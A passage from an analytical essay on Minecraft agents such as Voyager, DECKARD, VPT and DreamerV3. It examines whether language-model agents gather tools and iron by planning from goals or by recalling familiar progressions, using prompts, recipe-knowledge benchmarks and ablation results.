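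The designers also instruct GPT-4 to make every program check whether the character has the required items and, if not, collect them first. They do this because other programs will reuse it later, when the character's inventory may be different. So once GPT-4 has chosen an iron pickaxe as the task, it is following an instruction when it fetches the sticks and the iron. It still needs knowledge and some planning to work out which items the task requires.

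When the character tries to craft something without the ingredients, Voyager's crafting function counts what is missing for each of the item's recipes and reports the shortfall for the recipe closest to complete. A torch, for example, takes a stick and either coal or charcoal. If the character has charcoal but no stick, the coal recipe lacks two ingredients and the charcoal recipe lacks one, so the function reports that the character needs one more stick. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a character that cannot make an iron chestplate learns that it needs seven more iron ingots.

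The software has thus done one step of the planner's work by subtracting what the character has from what the recipe takes. It does this for only one level of ingredients. The message about the chestplate doesn't include the facts that ingots come from raw iron, that smelting needs a furnace, or that mining the ore needs a stone pickaxe. An agent with no knowledge of Minecraft could still work out part of the dependency graph by attempting things and reading the error messages, but it would have to know an item's name before it could try to get it.

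*Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), a developer's notes on reusing Voyager's design, describes other functions that send messages. The smelting function reports an invalid fuel or ingredient, and the mining function sends a message suggesting exploring first if the block isn't nearby.

All of these messages reach GPT-4 when it writes code. They are not in the curriculum prompt, which contains only the names of the tasks that succeeded or failed. They help explain why Voyager collected two sticks for a stone shovel, but not why it was making a shovel. Voyager found fewer items when Wang and colleagues ran it without this feedback.

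The messages complicate any test with altered recipes. If an experimenter changes a recipe and the messages change with it, the agent learns the new ingredients after one failed attempt, without having to experiment. If the messages don't change, the software gives the agent false information.

One of the critic's examples contains a judgement about which items are worth having. The task is to put useless items into a chest, and the character fails because 28 of its 36 inventory slots are still full when it should get down to 20. The sample advice is to deposit copper blocks, diorite, granite, deepslate, feathers and leather. Human players use feathers for arrows and leather for books and armour, so whether an item is useless depends on the character's goal, which the example doesn't mention. An agent that keeps its iron pickaxe and puts away its feathers may be following this example.

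### Hand-written skills and tasks with a stated goal

Voyager's skill library is empty at the start of a normal run, so the designers did not supply finished programs for each step of the ladder. Someone who reuses the design may well do so. The developer's notes recommend writing twelve functions by hand before testing any social behaviour between characters. These functions include collecting logs and making planks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, coal and smelted iron, in that order. A language model that picks from these functions will probably follow the usual progression even if it knows little about Minecraft. The notes also describe Voyager's curriculum as a way to prevent idle wandering by keeping the agent on tasks that advance the game.

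The public version of Voyager can also start with a library of programs from one of the original runs. Wang and colleagues provide these libraries for users who want the agent to carry out a particular task, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe. In this mode, GPT-4 breaks the task into subgoals without using the curriculum, and Voyager works through them with the stored programs.

This mode resembles planning from a goal much more closely than the normal mode does. But the instructions say that the breakdown may occasionally be illogical, and they advise the user to run it again if the subgoals look flawed. A sensible-looking plan may therefore be one that a person kept after rejecting others, so anyone using such plans as evidence should also count the rejected ones.

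### Where other agents get the order

Wang and colleagues contrast Voyager with earlier Minecraft agents in which a language model split a given task into subgoals by following the game's recipes. They call their own curriculum "bottom-up". GPT-4 starts from what the character has and proposes a task slightly beyond it. The design doesn't require GPT-4 to work back from a goal when choosing a task, although GPT-4 may do so on its own.

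*Ghost in the Minecraft*, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues released in the same month as Voyager, works in the opposite direction, starting from an item that the user names. A language model looks up text in a Minecraft wiki and recipe lists, then writes down the materials and tool that the item requires. It does the same for each of those requirements until it reaches things that require nothing else. Another part of the system plans the actions for each subgoal and keeps a written record of plans that worked to draw on later.

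This agent certainly gathers iron because its goal requires iron. But the designers wrote the procedure for working backwards from the goal, and wiki editors wrote the facts. The language model has to read a passage correctly and extract the requirements. The system as a whole therefore does means-end reasoning, but its behaviour reveals little about whether a language model would reason that way without being made to. The agent would still be a good candidate for an altered-rules test, because an experimenter could edit the recipe texts and see whether the plan changed accordingly.

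SPRING, an agent for the game Crafter, gets the rules from the LaTeX source of the academic paper that introduced the game. Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Reasoning or Reciting?*) gave this source to a language model, along with a description of what the agent currently observes and a set of questions about the game. The questions form a graph that shows which answers depend on others. The model answers the earlier questions first, and the final answer gives the agent's next action.

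The prompt contains the rules, so SPRING depends less on recalling them than Voyager does. But SPRING isn't a clean test of reasoning, because its questions guide the model through the decision, much as the backward procedure does in *Ghost in the Minecraft*. Crafter's tool progression also resembles Minecraft's, so guesses based on Minecraft would often be right. Testing whether the model uses the paper would require giving it a paper with different rules.

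### What the prompts leave open

Most of the rules in Voyager's curriculum prompt don't favour iron. Collecting a new flower, catching a fish or making a dye is specific, easy, novel and possible to check from the inventory. Only the instruction to upgrade with better materials and the goal of becoming the best player favour better tools. If those two passages cause the agent to move on to better tools, an agent without them would collect a wide variety of things and reach iron late or not at all. If GPT-4 infers without them that iron makes a dozen further items available, the agent would move on to better tools anyway.

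Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison. Two of their experiments replaced the whole curriculum, but none kept it and removed only individual rules. AutoGPT made iron tools without the curriculum prompt, which partly answers the question but doesn't show whether it was relying on recall or planning.

The prompt requires GPT-4 to write a few words of reasoning before each task, but those words are weak evidence that it is reasoning from a goal. A model that was only continuing a familiar list could also write a plausible reason for the next entry, such as that a stone pickaxe is more efficient than a wooden one. Explanations that named a specific later use, with the right quantities, would be stronger evidence.

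The agreement between Voyager's three runs does not help much either. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.1 for choosing tasks and to 0 for everything else. At such low values, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time. GPT-4 also had the same goal, rules and sample answer in all three runs, which differed mainly in the worlds around the character.

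## How accurately language models know Minecraft's recipes

Voyager's standing prompts omit the rules that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe and mining diamond ore requires an iron one. Voyager still mined iron in all three main runs, so GPT-4 probably knew a good deal about the game before it played. Researchers can measure such knowledge by questioning a model about Minecraft without letting it play.

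A good score shows how far an agent could get with the facts the model knows, but not whether the model recites or plans, because a memorized tool order and a plan built from remembered recipes depend on the same facts. The model's wrong answers give some idea of how it produces the right ones.

### Codex's answers for 391 items

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, asked a language model for the whole dependency graph. Their agent, DECKARD, starts with this graph and corrects it by playing. The model was Codex, which OpenAI trained to write code, so the researchers worded the request as unfinished code, a list of Minecraft items for Codex to complete. Each entry gives an item's ingredients and their amounts, the tool needed to collect it, and whether making it takes a crafting table or a furnace. The researchers wrote the entries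 for the diamond and the diamond pickaxe as examples, then had Codex write one for each of 391 items.

They also separately scored a group of 37 of these items, which they called the tool technology tree. It consists of 25 tools and the things players need to make them, such as sticks, ore and a furnace.

| What Codex had to get right | All 391 items | 37 tool-tree items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players collect the item or craft it | 57% | 100% |
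| Whether it takes a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| Ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| Ingredients and amounts | 55% | 69% |

Codex added a false prerequisite to only 8% of tool-tree items but left out a real one for 26%. Across all items, it added false prerequisites to 42% and left out real ones for 35%.

These scores are for single items, and a plan needs many. Getting from an empty inventory to an iron pickaxe involves eleven items, counting the first log and the pickaxe itself. If Codex had an independent 69% chance of getting each one exactly right, it would get all eleven right only about 2% of the time (0.69¹¹). At 81%, the figure is about 10%. The real chance could be much higher, because a model that gets one step of a common route right will probably get the others right too. Some mistakes are also harmless. Codex's most common error was getting amounts wrong, which often just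 left DECKARD with more material than it needed.

Codex's graph helped a lot despite its errors. DECKARD took 2.6 million game steps to learn to make a stone pickaxe with the graph and 32 million without it. It practised collecting fifteen different things on average without the graph, but only those that seemed necessary for the pickaxe, such as logs and cobblestone, when it had the graph. This is goal-directed gathering based on remembered recipes, but an ordinary algorithm worked back from the pickaxe, so the result is not evidence about Codex's own planning.

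### Why the tool recipes score higher

A model that learned Minecraft from text should know most about the items people write about most often. Nearly every beginner's guide covers pickaxes, but few people write about purpur pillars, a decorative block. Nottingham and colleagues suggest this explanation, noting that tool-tree items are more common. If they are right, a model's knowledge is most reliable for items in the tool tree. An agent that proposes the tasks it knows best would then tend to work up the tool tree whatever its goal.

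Other causes could produce the same gap, though. The 25 tools are five kinds in five materials, and each kind has one recipe pattern. A pickaxe, for example, always takes three pieces of its material and two sticks. A model that has learned the five patterns can work out the recipe for a golden hoe without having read it. The worked examples in the prompt also helped with tools more than with anything else. The diamond pickaxe example shows the pattern for the other four pickaxes, and the diamond entry includes the rule that mining it takes an iron pickaxe.

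Common sense is another possible cause. To filter out tasks that depend on knowledge of Minecraft, Ju and colleagues used a prompt about whether someone who had never played could work out what to do. They gave smelting iron in a furnace as an example of something people know from the real world, and building a Nether portal as an example of something they could only learn from the game. Much of the tool ladder, like smelting iron, is familiar from the real world.

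Regularity can't be the whole explanation, because Codex did not apply the patterns consistently. Its recipes were inexact for 31% of the tool-tree items, or roughly ten of them. Only six of the craftable items in that group are not tools, so Codex must have made mistakes with at least a few of the 25 tools. Carpets and beds would make a useful comparison, because they come in sixteen colours and have recipes as regular as the tools', but guides cover them much less. If a model did well on them, that would show that regularity matters more than frequency.

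### A smaller model's graph

Results for one model don't carry over to others. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for the prerequisites of 67 items, ranging from wooden tools to armour and redstone devices (Minecraft's version of electrical machinery). They also asked about any unlisted items that the model mentioned in its answers, which brought the total to 75.

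Qwen gave the right ingredients for 23% of the items, and both the right ingredients and the right amounts for 8%. It listed an unnecessary ingredient for 57% of the items and left out a necessary one for 57%. About 8% of the items did not exist in Minecraft, and 23% depended on one of these invented items, so nobody could have made that 23% by following the graph.

Lee and colleagues argue for an agent that corrects such a graph from experience. Before any correction, the graph and three human-written plans were enough to obtain only 16 of the 67 items. The item lists and prompts differ from those for Codex, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent that relied only on this model's memory would get stuck early, and a study of agents built on small models may reveal little about GPT-4.

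### Plancraft: crafting with and without the recipe

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) tests both whether models know recipes and whether they can use them. It reproduces Minecraft's crafting window, which has a three-by-three ingredient grid and 36 inventory slots. The model gets a target, such as a green bed, and an inventory with the necessary materials and 4, 8 or 16 irrelevant items. It has up to 30 actions to move or smelt items.

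Many of Plancraft's 634 recipes work only if the ingredients are in the right squares. A model may know that a wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks and still fail by putting them in the wrong squares.

Plancraft also has a lookup tool that always returns the correct recipe, including the position of each ingredient. Dagan and colleagues ran the same models with and without it. In the runs below, the models could write down their thoughts between actions.

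| Model | Tasks completed without lookup | With lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 22% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of these open models, the difference of 41 percentage points is a rough measure of how much it lost by not knowing recipes and their layouts. Even with the lookup tool, it failed 69% of the hardest tasks. Those failures must come mostly from planning, keeping track of items or moving them correctly, since the recipes were there for the asking. (Models sometimes didn't ask.)

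The unusual format also lowered the scores. When Dagan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,145 solutions from a hand-written planner, its success rate without lookup rose from 4% to 40%. Those solutions taught it recipes as well as the format, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

In 17% of the tasks, Dagan and colleagues removed an essential material so that the item could not be made. In some runs, the model could stop and declare a task impossible, which is hard to judge without the recipe. They scored these judgments with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most impossible tasks and rarely gives up on possible ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45 without lookup and 0.71 with it. The option to give up hurt weaker models. The small Llama's success rate with lookup fell from 22% to 12% because it abandoned tasks it could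 have finished.

GPT-4 has to make a similar judgement in Voyager, where the curriculum prompt instructs it to avoid tasks that are too hard for the character's current resources. A model can't follow that instruction well without knowing roughly what each task requires. This is one reason an agent might keep to the tool ladder, where its knowledge is best, and neglect things that are just as easy to make.

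### Models from 2025 and 2026

Some tests of newer models supply the recipes, so a good score is not evidence that the model recalled them. TextCraft, a text-only crafting game based on Minecraft, is one example. The prompt in *BiPACE* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, lists TextCraft's recipes and includes the instruction "do not invent new recipes".

Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, had three open models, the largest with 90 billion parameters, write plans for 66 Minecraft crafting tasks. When the prompt did not list the required materials and tools, between 14% and 37% of the plans could have worked, depending on the model and the rest of the prompt. With the list, 83% to 100% could have worked. But the list gave the total amounts for the whole task, so the models had less arithmetic and planning to do as well as less to remember.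 Leung and colleagues also judged the plans against the same graph that produced the list, which favoured the models that had it.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), the newest broad measurement, tested 27 models on 700 questions whose answers were on the Minecraft Wiki by March 2025. One question was what a skeleton horse drops when a player kills it (bones). Answering from memory, the models scored 24% on average. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 54%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 38%. With five passages from the wiki added to each prompt, the average rose to 69%.

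These scores don't estimate recipe knowledge, because the questions come from all over the wiki and many are about details that most players never need. The commercial models were all smaller versions, such as "mini" and "Flash", and the strongest models of 2026 probably know more. Larger open models gave more accurate answers when they had the wiki passages.

The standard progression is much easier. The model behind the stripped-down *OpenKAGE* agents probably knew most of it, since about half of the agents reached diamond, although the game's responses would have helped them correct mistakes. So a current model may know this progression well and still get nearly half of a broad set of Minecraft questions wrong, as one would expect if it learned the game from what people write.

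### Recipes for things that did not exist

According to Wang and colleagues, Voyager's curriculum sometimes proposed a copper chestplate as well as the copper sword, neither of which existed in the game at the time. Minecraft did have copper ingots, and it had swords and chestplates in iron and gold. The acacia axe that GPT-4 tried to craft is a similar mistake, because players can make doors and boats from acacia wood. In each case, GPT-4 extended a real pattern to an item that the pattern didn't cover.

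A guide to the standard game would not include a copper sword, so GPT-4 was not copying such a guide line by line. But players had made modified versions of Minecraft with copper tools before 2023, and GPT-4 may have read about them. The acacia axe is harder to explain this way, though a modified version could have included one too.

Some of Codex's errors clearly weren't copied. In its graph, planks and crafting tables required each other, as did logs and wooden axes. Nobody could start a game under those rules, and no guide would contain them. The errors seem to come from answering questions about one item at a time without checking that the answers fit together. Nottingham and colleagues had to remove these loops with a separate procedure before DECKARD could use the graph.

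GPT-4 could infer that copper swords exist by extending a pattern, without reasoning from a goal. The invented items are evidence against word-for-word recitation, but they fit a looser version in which the model reproduces the general shape of a progression and fills in the details. They fit planning from mistaken beliefs equally well, since a copper sword would have added a new item to Voyager's collection.

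GPT-4's guess about copper later came partly true. Thakur and colleagues list copper tools among the things added to the game after March 2025, and the wiki has included copper armour for horses since July of that year. They tested models with questions about additions too recent for the models to know. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B answered none, because no such item existed, and Llama 3.3 70B answered eight. The correct answer is four. Across 300 questions about recent additions, 32% of the models' answers without wiki passages claimed that the item or feature didn't exist. So language models can reject real items as well as invent ones that aren't in the game.

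OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20% without help on the 300 questions about new additions, although its training data ended before the wiki had any of these pages. Thakur and colleagues attribute its correct answers to guessing from older, general rules of the game. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has read it somewhere, and some of the recipes that Codex got right may have been good guesses.

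### How much Minecraft text there is to learn from

In 2022, Fan, Wang and colleagues, several of whom later helped build Voyager, collected a sample of what people publish online about Minecraft and filtered it for quality. *MineDojo* includes more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, which together run for 33 years and have 2.2 billion words of English transcripts. It also includes 6,735 pages of a Minecraft wiki, and more than 340,000 posts and 6.6 million comments from the game's main forum on Reddit.

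The form of this material may matter as much as the amount. Leung and colleagues point out that the wiki shows crafting recipes as images, so they had to add the recipes as text from the game's files. A model that learned only from the wiki's text would miss many of the recipe grids and have to pick up recipes from descriptions, conversations and code. People who describe a recipe in passing often name the ingredients without the amounts or the layout. That might be why Codex knew ingredients better than amounts, and might explain some of the models' trouble with Plancraft's grid.

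OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included any of this material or how often it described the tool ladder. Indirect evidence strongly suggests that GPT-4 learned about Minecraft from text about the game, because it used the game's item names correctly from the start of its runs and Wang and colleagues did not train it further. It is much harder to tell whether a particular proposal, such as making a stone pickaxe after a wooden one, came from a guide, from scattered facts or from a guess.

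Researchers could study this with a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 3, by counting how often each recipe appears in the data and checking whether the model makes more mistakes with the rare ones. But OLMo 3 answered only 17% of the *DeclineCraft* questions correctly from memory, so it would be a weak stand-in for GPT-4.

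## Experiments that replace parts of the agent in the ordinary game

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest the same, so any change in the results comes from that part. Wang and colleagues tested seven ablated versions of Voyager and counted the different items each one found. They gave exact figures for three of them. The estimated counts in the table assume a comparison with the full version's average of 63 items.

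| What changed | Effect on items found | Jobs that GPT-4 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws set the tasks | 93% fewer (about 4 items) | writing code, judging results |
| A handwritten list sets the tasks | fewer | writing code, judging results |
| No critic | 73% fewer (about 17 items) | choosing tasks, writing code |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | 82% fewer (about 11 items) | choosing tasks, judging results |
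| No skill library | progress levels off late in the run | all three |
| No environment feedback | fewer | all three |
| No error messages from the code | fewer | all three |

GPT-4 chose the tasks in five of the seven versions, with all its knowledge of Minecraft available, and did not choose tasks in the other two. No version had a language model choose tasks without its knowledge of the game, which would test most directly whether the choices come from recitation.

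### Random and handwritten tasks

For the random curriculum, Wang and colleagues made a pool of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, and the software picked each task from it at random. The first task might be a clock, which takes gold and redstone and therefore an iron pickaxe. GPT-4 had four rounds to write a program that would get one, starting with bare hands. Forty such failures use up a whole run of 160 iterations. Wang and colleagues explain the 93% drop similarly, saying that some tasks may be too hard when attempted out of order.

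This experiment removed the order of the tasks but very little of the knowledge. The pool contained only real, obtainable items, so the agent was never asked for something that doesn't exist, such as a copper sword. GPT-4 still wrote the programs, with all the recipes it remembered and an instruction to collect whatever was missing. The drop therefore shows that Voyager needs its tasks in a workable order, which could come from reasoning from a goal or from reciting a good guide.

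The random curriculum was also a rough test of planning, since it gave GPT-4 distant goals and left it to work out the steps. GPT-4 rarely succeeded, but even someone who knows every recipe would find it hard to write a single program that takes the character from an empty inventory to a clock, and the character also has to find gold.

A workable order for gathering items doesn't have to come from a language model. Two years before Voyager, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to fetch any of 107 Minecraft items on request, with five minutes for each. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. They counted an item as learned if the agent got it at least 5% of the time. With random requests,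 the agent learned 17 items. It learned 82 when the software concentrated on items whose success rates were changing and gave a bonus for any item the agent could not yet get reliably. The 82 included all the surface and stone items, most of the iron ones and a few made of diamond. The software tracked only what the agent was getting better or worse at, without a guide or any reasoning about recipes.

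Random requests did much better when the agent also received the bonus, reaching about 70 items. So a random order does less harm if something else pushes the agent towards things within its reach. Each method had only one run, which took 21 days on 32 GPUs. Voyager's random version had no such bonus, which may partly explain its large drop.

The handwritten curriculum is the ten-task route to a diamond described earlier. Wang and colleagues report that it did worse than the automatic curriculum, and they attribute this to its inability to respond to the agent's situation. A simpler reason is that an agent that completes all ten tasks will have held twelve kinds of item, from the log to the diamond, plus whatever it picks up along the way. It could hardly match an agent that found 63, even if it got to the diamond sooner. A fairer comparison would have measured how long each version took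 to make an iron pickaxe.

The result rules out the possibility that GPT-4 only recites the standard diamond route. GPT-4 could still be reciting a longer guide that includes side tasks such as fishing and making armour.

### The critic, the code writer and the skill library

The version without a critic could not tell when a task was finished. It used four rounds of code on every task, even if the first program had worked, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in a run. The full Voyager could move on after one successful round. Some of the 73% drop must come from these unnecessary rounds, and some from the agent leaving tasks unfinished. Neither cause has much to do with how GPT-4 decides what to gather.

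Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 only as the model that writes the code, and kept GPT-4 as task chooser and critic. The version with GPT-4 writing the code found 5.7 times as many items, which they attribute to its better coding ability. That is mostly right, but writing a program to make an iron pickaxe also requires knowing the recipe, so a gap in Minecraft knowledge could account for part of the difference. Because GPT-4 proposed the tasks in both versions, the experiment also shows that the item count reveals little about the task chooser.

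Removing the skill library hardly affected the agent's early progress through the tool tiers. Without it, the agent made its first stone tool after 9 iterations on average, compared with 11 for the full version, and its first iron tool after 29, compared with 21. With three runs each, these differences are within the normal variation between runs. No run without the library made a diamond tool, but only one of the three with it did. So the order of tools up to iron does not come from the programs stored in the library.

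Of the parts replaced, the environment feedback comes closest to being a source of game knowledge. If GPT-4 had recalled every recipe and tracked the inventory perfectly, the messages about missing ingredients would have been redundant. Voyager found fewer items without them, so GPT-4 needed help with recipes, inventory tracking or both. But removing the feedback takes away recipe facts supplied by the software, not those GPT-4 learned in training.

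No ablation replaced GPT-4 as the task chooser with an equally capable model that had never read about Minecraft. Such a model would be hard to find because text about the game is all over the internet. Researchers working on later agents, including ADAM, instead changed the recipes so that the model's knowledge of them was wrong.

### AutoGPT and the other baselines

Voyager's competitors differ from it in several ways, so comparing them with Voyager is not an ablation. They are still useful here because they were given only the goal of getting as many items as possible, without the curriculum prompt and its instruction to upgrade tools with better materials.

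ReAct, which alternates between writing down its reasoning and acting, found between two and four items per run, such as dirt, sand and bamboo. Reflexion adds a step for reviewing mistakes, and it also had Voyager's critic. It found five items in every run and got no further than a crafting table. Both agents had a goal that the tool ladder serves and ran on a model with knowledge of the ladder, but neither made a wooden pickaxe.

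AutoGPT, which works through subgoals, did better. If three subgoals in a row produce nothing new, it has GPT-4 write another set. The published lists of what it collected contain 11, 22 and 25 items. The second and third lists include wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. The first has no tools, only wood, sticks, a crafting table, dirt, seeds and items from killing farm animals.

The first list conflicts with the reported iron tools in all three AutoGPT runs. The reported average of 135 iterations, with a standard deviation of 103, is also inconsistent with a limit of 160 iterations. Three numbers that average 135 and don't exceed 160 cannot have a standard deviation above about 43, so at least one must have been well over 160. Perhaps Wang and colleagues let AutoGPT run past the limit when they timed its tools but ended the item lists at 160, which would explain both problems. This is a guess,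 and nothing here depends on the three-out-of-three figure or on the average.

The item lists are safer evidence, since their average of 19 items is consistent with Voyager's published lead. They confirm that GPT-4 can guide an agent as far as iron without being told to improve its tools, but they don't show whether it does so by recall or by planning. The ReAct and Reflexion results suggest that knowledge and a suitable goal are not enough, and that explicitly asking for subgoals helps.

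### Agents trained without language

Other agents have progressed through the same tech tree without a language model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program that starts with no knowledge of Minecraft. It learns a "world model", a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its play by practising on those predictions. It receives a small image of the game along with numbers such as its health and the contents of its inventory.

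DreamerV3 received one point for each of twelve items, the first time it got the item in an episode. An episode lasts up to 30 minutes. The items were:

- log, planks, stick and crafting table
- wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe and furnace
- iron ore, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond

DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. This took nine days on one GPU because it played 64 games at once. All ten training runs found at least one diamond, though by the end DreamerV3 was finding diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues gave three other learning algorithms the same rewards. Some got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

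The researchers supplied the list of worthwhile items, so DreamerV3's progress through it is no evidence that an agent with some other goal would progress the same way. However, an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, and only the first ingot earned a point. DreamerV3 had to learn to value the second and third because they led to the pickaxe. This is a small case of an agent gathering a resource to get something else later, and it cannot be recitation, because the agent had read nothing. But DreamerV3 learned this over many attempts, whereas Bostrom's argument is about agents that recognise what is useful by reasoning.

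OpenAI's VPT learned from videos of people playing Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, collected about 70,000 hours of usable video from the internet, using search terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Because online videos don't record which keys the player pressed, the team paid contractors to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers the keys from the picture. They then trained a larger network to predict a player's next action, which took nine days on 720 GPUs.

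The resulting agent had no goal and did what players tend to do. It chopped trees, made planks and sometimes made a crafting table. It made about one table every five hours, compared with more than five an hour for the contractors. It also picked flowers, made dyes, hunted animals and searched villages for chests. It did not progress to wooden tools.

Baker and colleagues next trained it with rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This took 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 16.8 billion frames of play. The best version, which was first trained further on videos of the early game, made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent trained from scratch with the same rewards never learned to collect logs reliably. Breaking a log meant holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row, which an agent pressing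 buttons at random would almost never do.

DreamerV3 could learn from scratch partly because its version of the game was easier to control. Blocks broke more easily, and DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, while VPT had to drag ingredients into place with the mouse. Much of what VPT gained from video was therefore probably skill with the controls.

VPT's designers chose the rewards by starting with a diamond pickaxe and working backwards through the requirements of each item. They arrived at eleven cobblestone and three iron ore, the same amounts that a planner calculates for an iron pickaxe. The designers did this reasoning from the goal themselves, and the agent earned points for each piece of cobblestone, up to eleven, whether or not it could have worked out what the stone was for.

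In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe their agent, Dreamer 4, as the first to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play, with no practice in the game.

### What the recipes determine and what language knowledge saves

DreamerV3 could earn one point for each of twelve items, in any order, but Minecraft's rules limit the order in which a player can get them. The log comes first and the planks second, followed by the stick and crafting table in either order, then the wooden pickaxe and then cobblestone. The furnace can come before the stone pickaxe, between the stone pickaxe and the iron ore, or after the ore. The order of the last three items is fixed. A player who mines and crafts everything therefore has two times three, or six, possible orders, out of about 479 million ways to arrange twelve items.

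*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that one agent got around the rules by picking up small amounts of stone and iron from loot chests and from blocks that exploding monsters had broken. But such finds are rare, and any agent that gets all twelve items will almost certainly get them in one of the six orders, whether it planned the order, recited it or stumbled on it. We therefore need to explain why an agent goes after those items at all, and how quickly it finds a way to get them.

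Knowledge from language makes a big difference to speed, but comparing the 11 iterations Voyager needs to make a stone tool with DreamerV3's millions of steps does not isolate that difference. Hafner and colleagues point out that Voyager relies on Mineflayer, a library that people built specifically for Minecraft. Voyager's speed therefore reflects both GPT-4's knowledge and the work of the library's programmers.

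DECKARD allows a cleaner comparison, the closest to the ablation that Voyager lacks. Nottingham and colleagues ran the agent with and without the dependency graph that Codex had written and kept everything else the same. They tested it on the stone-pickaxe task and also with no target, when it tried to reach new items, much as Voyager does. In the second test, the agent without the graph took twice as long to learn that it could mine cobblestone with a wooden pickaxe. It kept trying combinations that produced nothing, while the agent with the graph concentrated on items that its current materials might let it reach.

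Once trained, the two versions succeeded equally often at the items Nottingham and colleagues tested, which ranged from logs to a stone pickaxe, a furnace and glass. The tests did not include iron or diamond, where a lack of guidance might lower success as well as slow training. Both versions also started with VPT's skills, so even the version without Codex's graph had learned from human players.

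In another experiment, Nottingham and colleagues started with a correct graph and randomly added or deleted requirements, so that some items appeared to need sand, for example. Even with many such errors, the agent learned to make a stone pickaxe faster than it did with no graph. An approximate memory of the recipes is enough to narrow the search, and the agent can correct the errors as it plays.

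## What the agents collected, and whether it changed with the goal

Wang and colleagues published a list of everything that Voyager collected in each of its three main runs. The lists leave out amounts and aren't in order of collection (the first one starts with iron ingots), so they can't show what the agent took first or how much of it. They do allow a rough estimate of how much of the collecting helped the agent get anything else. (The 2024 journal version by Wang and colleagues lowers Voyager's lead over the next best agent from 3.3 to 3.1 times as many items, so some counts may have changed since.)

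### What the first run's 63 items were for

The table sorts the first run's items by Minecraft's recipes and tool requirements.

| Role in this run | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| On the route to an iron pickaxe | 14 | oak and acacia logs, oak and acacia planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace, coal, raw iron, iron ingot, iron pickaxe |
| Useful for some other item on the list | 12 | string, bamboo, cactus, white wool, raw copper, copper ingot, sand, bucket, fishing rod, raw mutton, raw porkchop, cod |
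| Equipment that no other item required | 12 | stone and iron shovels, iron axe, wooden hoe, shears, wooden and iron swords, shield, four pieces of iron armour |
| Other products that no other item required | 11 | chest, bed, scaffolding, lightning rod, copper block, sandstone, green dye, water bucket, three cooked foods |
| Finds and by-products | 14 | dirt, grass block, gravel, flint, diorite, andesite, granite, sapling, rotten flesh, bone, ender pearl, lapis lazuli, pufferfish, azure bluet (a flower) |

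Some of this sorting is guesswork because, for instance, the agent could have got wool by shearing or killing sheep, and sandstone by crafting or digging.

Of the 63 items, 38 (60%) were not needed for any other item on the list. These were the 37 items in the last three groups and the iron pickaxe, since a stone pickaxe is enough for everything the agent mined in that run. Some of the 38 still helped indirectly. For example, a sword makes it easier to kill a skeleton for its bones.

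Voyager's goal is to discover as many different things as possible. Picking an azure bluet directly fulfils a small part of that goal, so it is not an instrumental subgoal, which would have to serve a further goal. An iron ingot, by contrast, is both a discovery and a means to more discoveries. Much of Voyager's gathering is therefore not evidence for instrumental convergence, even if GPT-4 reasoned carefully about every task.

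Making all the iron equipment on the first list takes at least 39 ingots, unless the agent found some pieces in chests. The pickaxe takes three, the armour 24, and the sword, axe, shovel, shears, bucket and shield another twelve. The agent spent this iron on new items, each of which counted towards its goal, though an observer might take it for stockpiling. The designers had also told GPT-4 to look for better equipment, and all three runs ended with a full set of iron armour.

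Only the third run collected gold, redstone and diamond, which require an iron pickaxe, and the agent made its diamonds into a sword. The first two runs' lists contain nothing that requires an iron pickaxe. A diamond pickaxe would have let the agent mine more materials, but a sword also counts as a new item and takes two diamonds instead of three.

### Cheap items the agents didn't make

An agent that reasoned strictly from the goal of variety would also have made many dull wooden items. Planks and sticks are enough for stairs, slabs, fences, fence gates, doors, trapdoors, pressure plates, buttons, signs, boats, bowls and ladders. Making one of each takes 13 logs (44 planks and 14 sticks) and gives the agent twelve new items without a trip underground, while 24 iron ingots make only the four pieces of armour.

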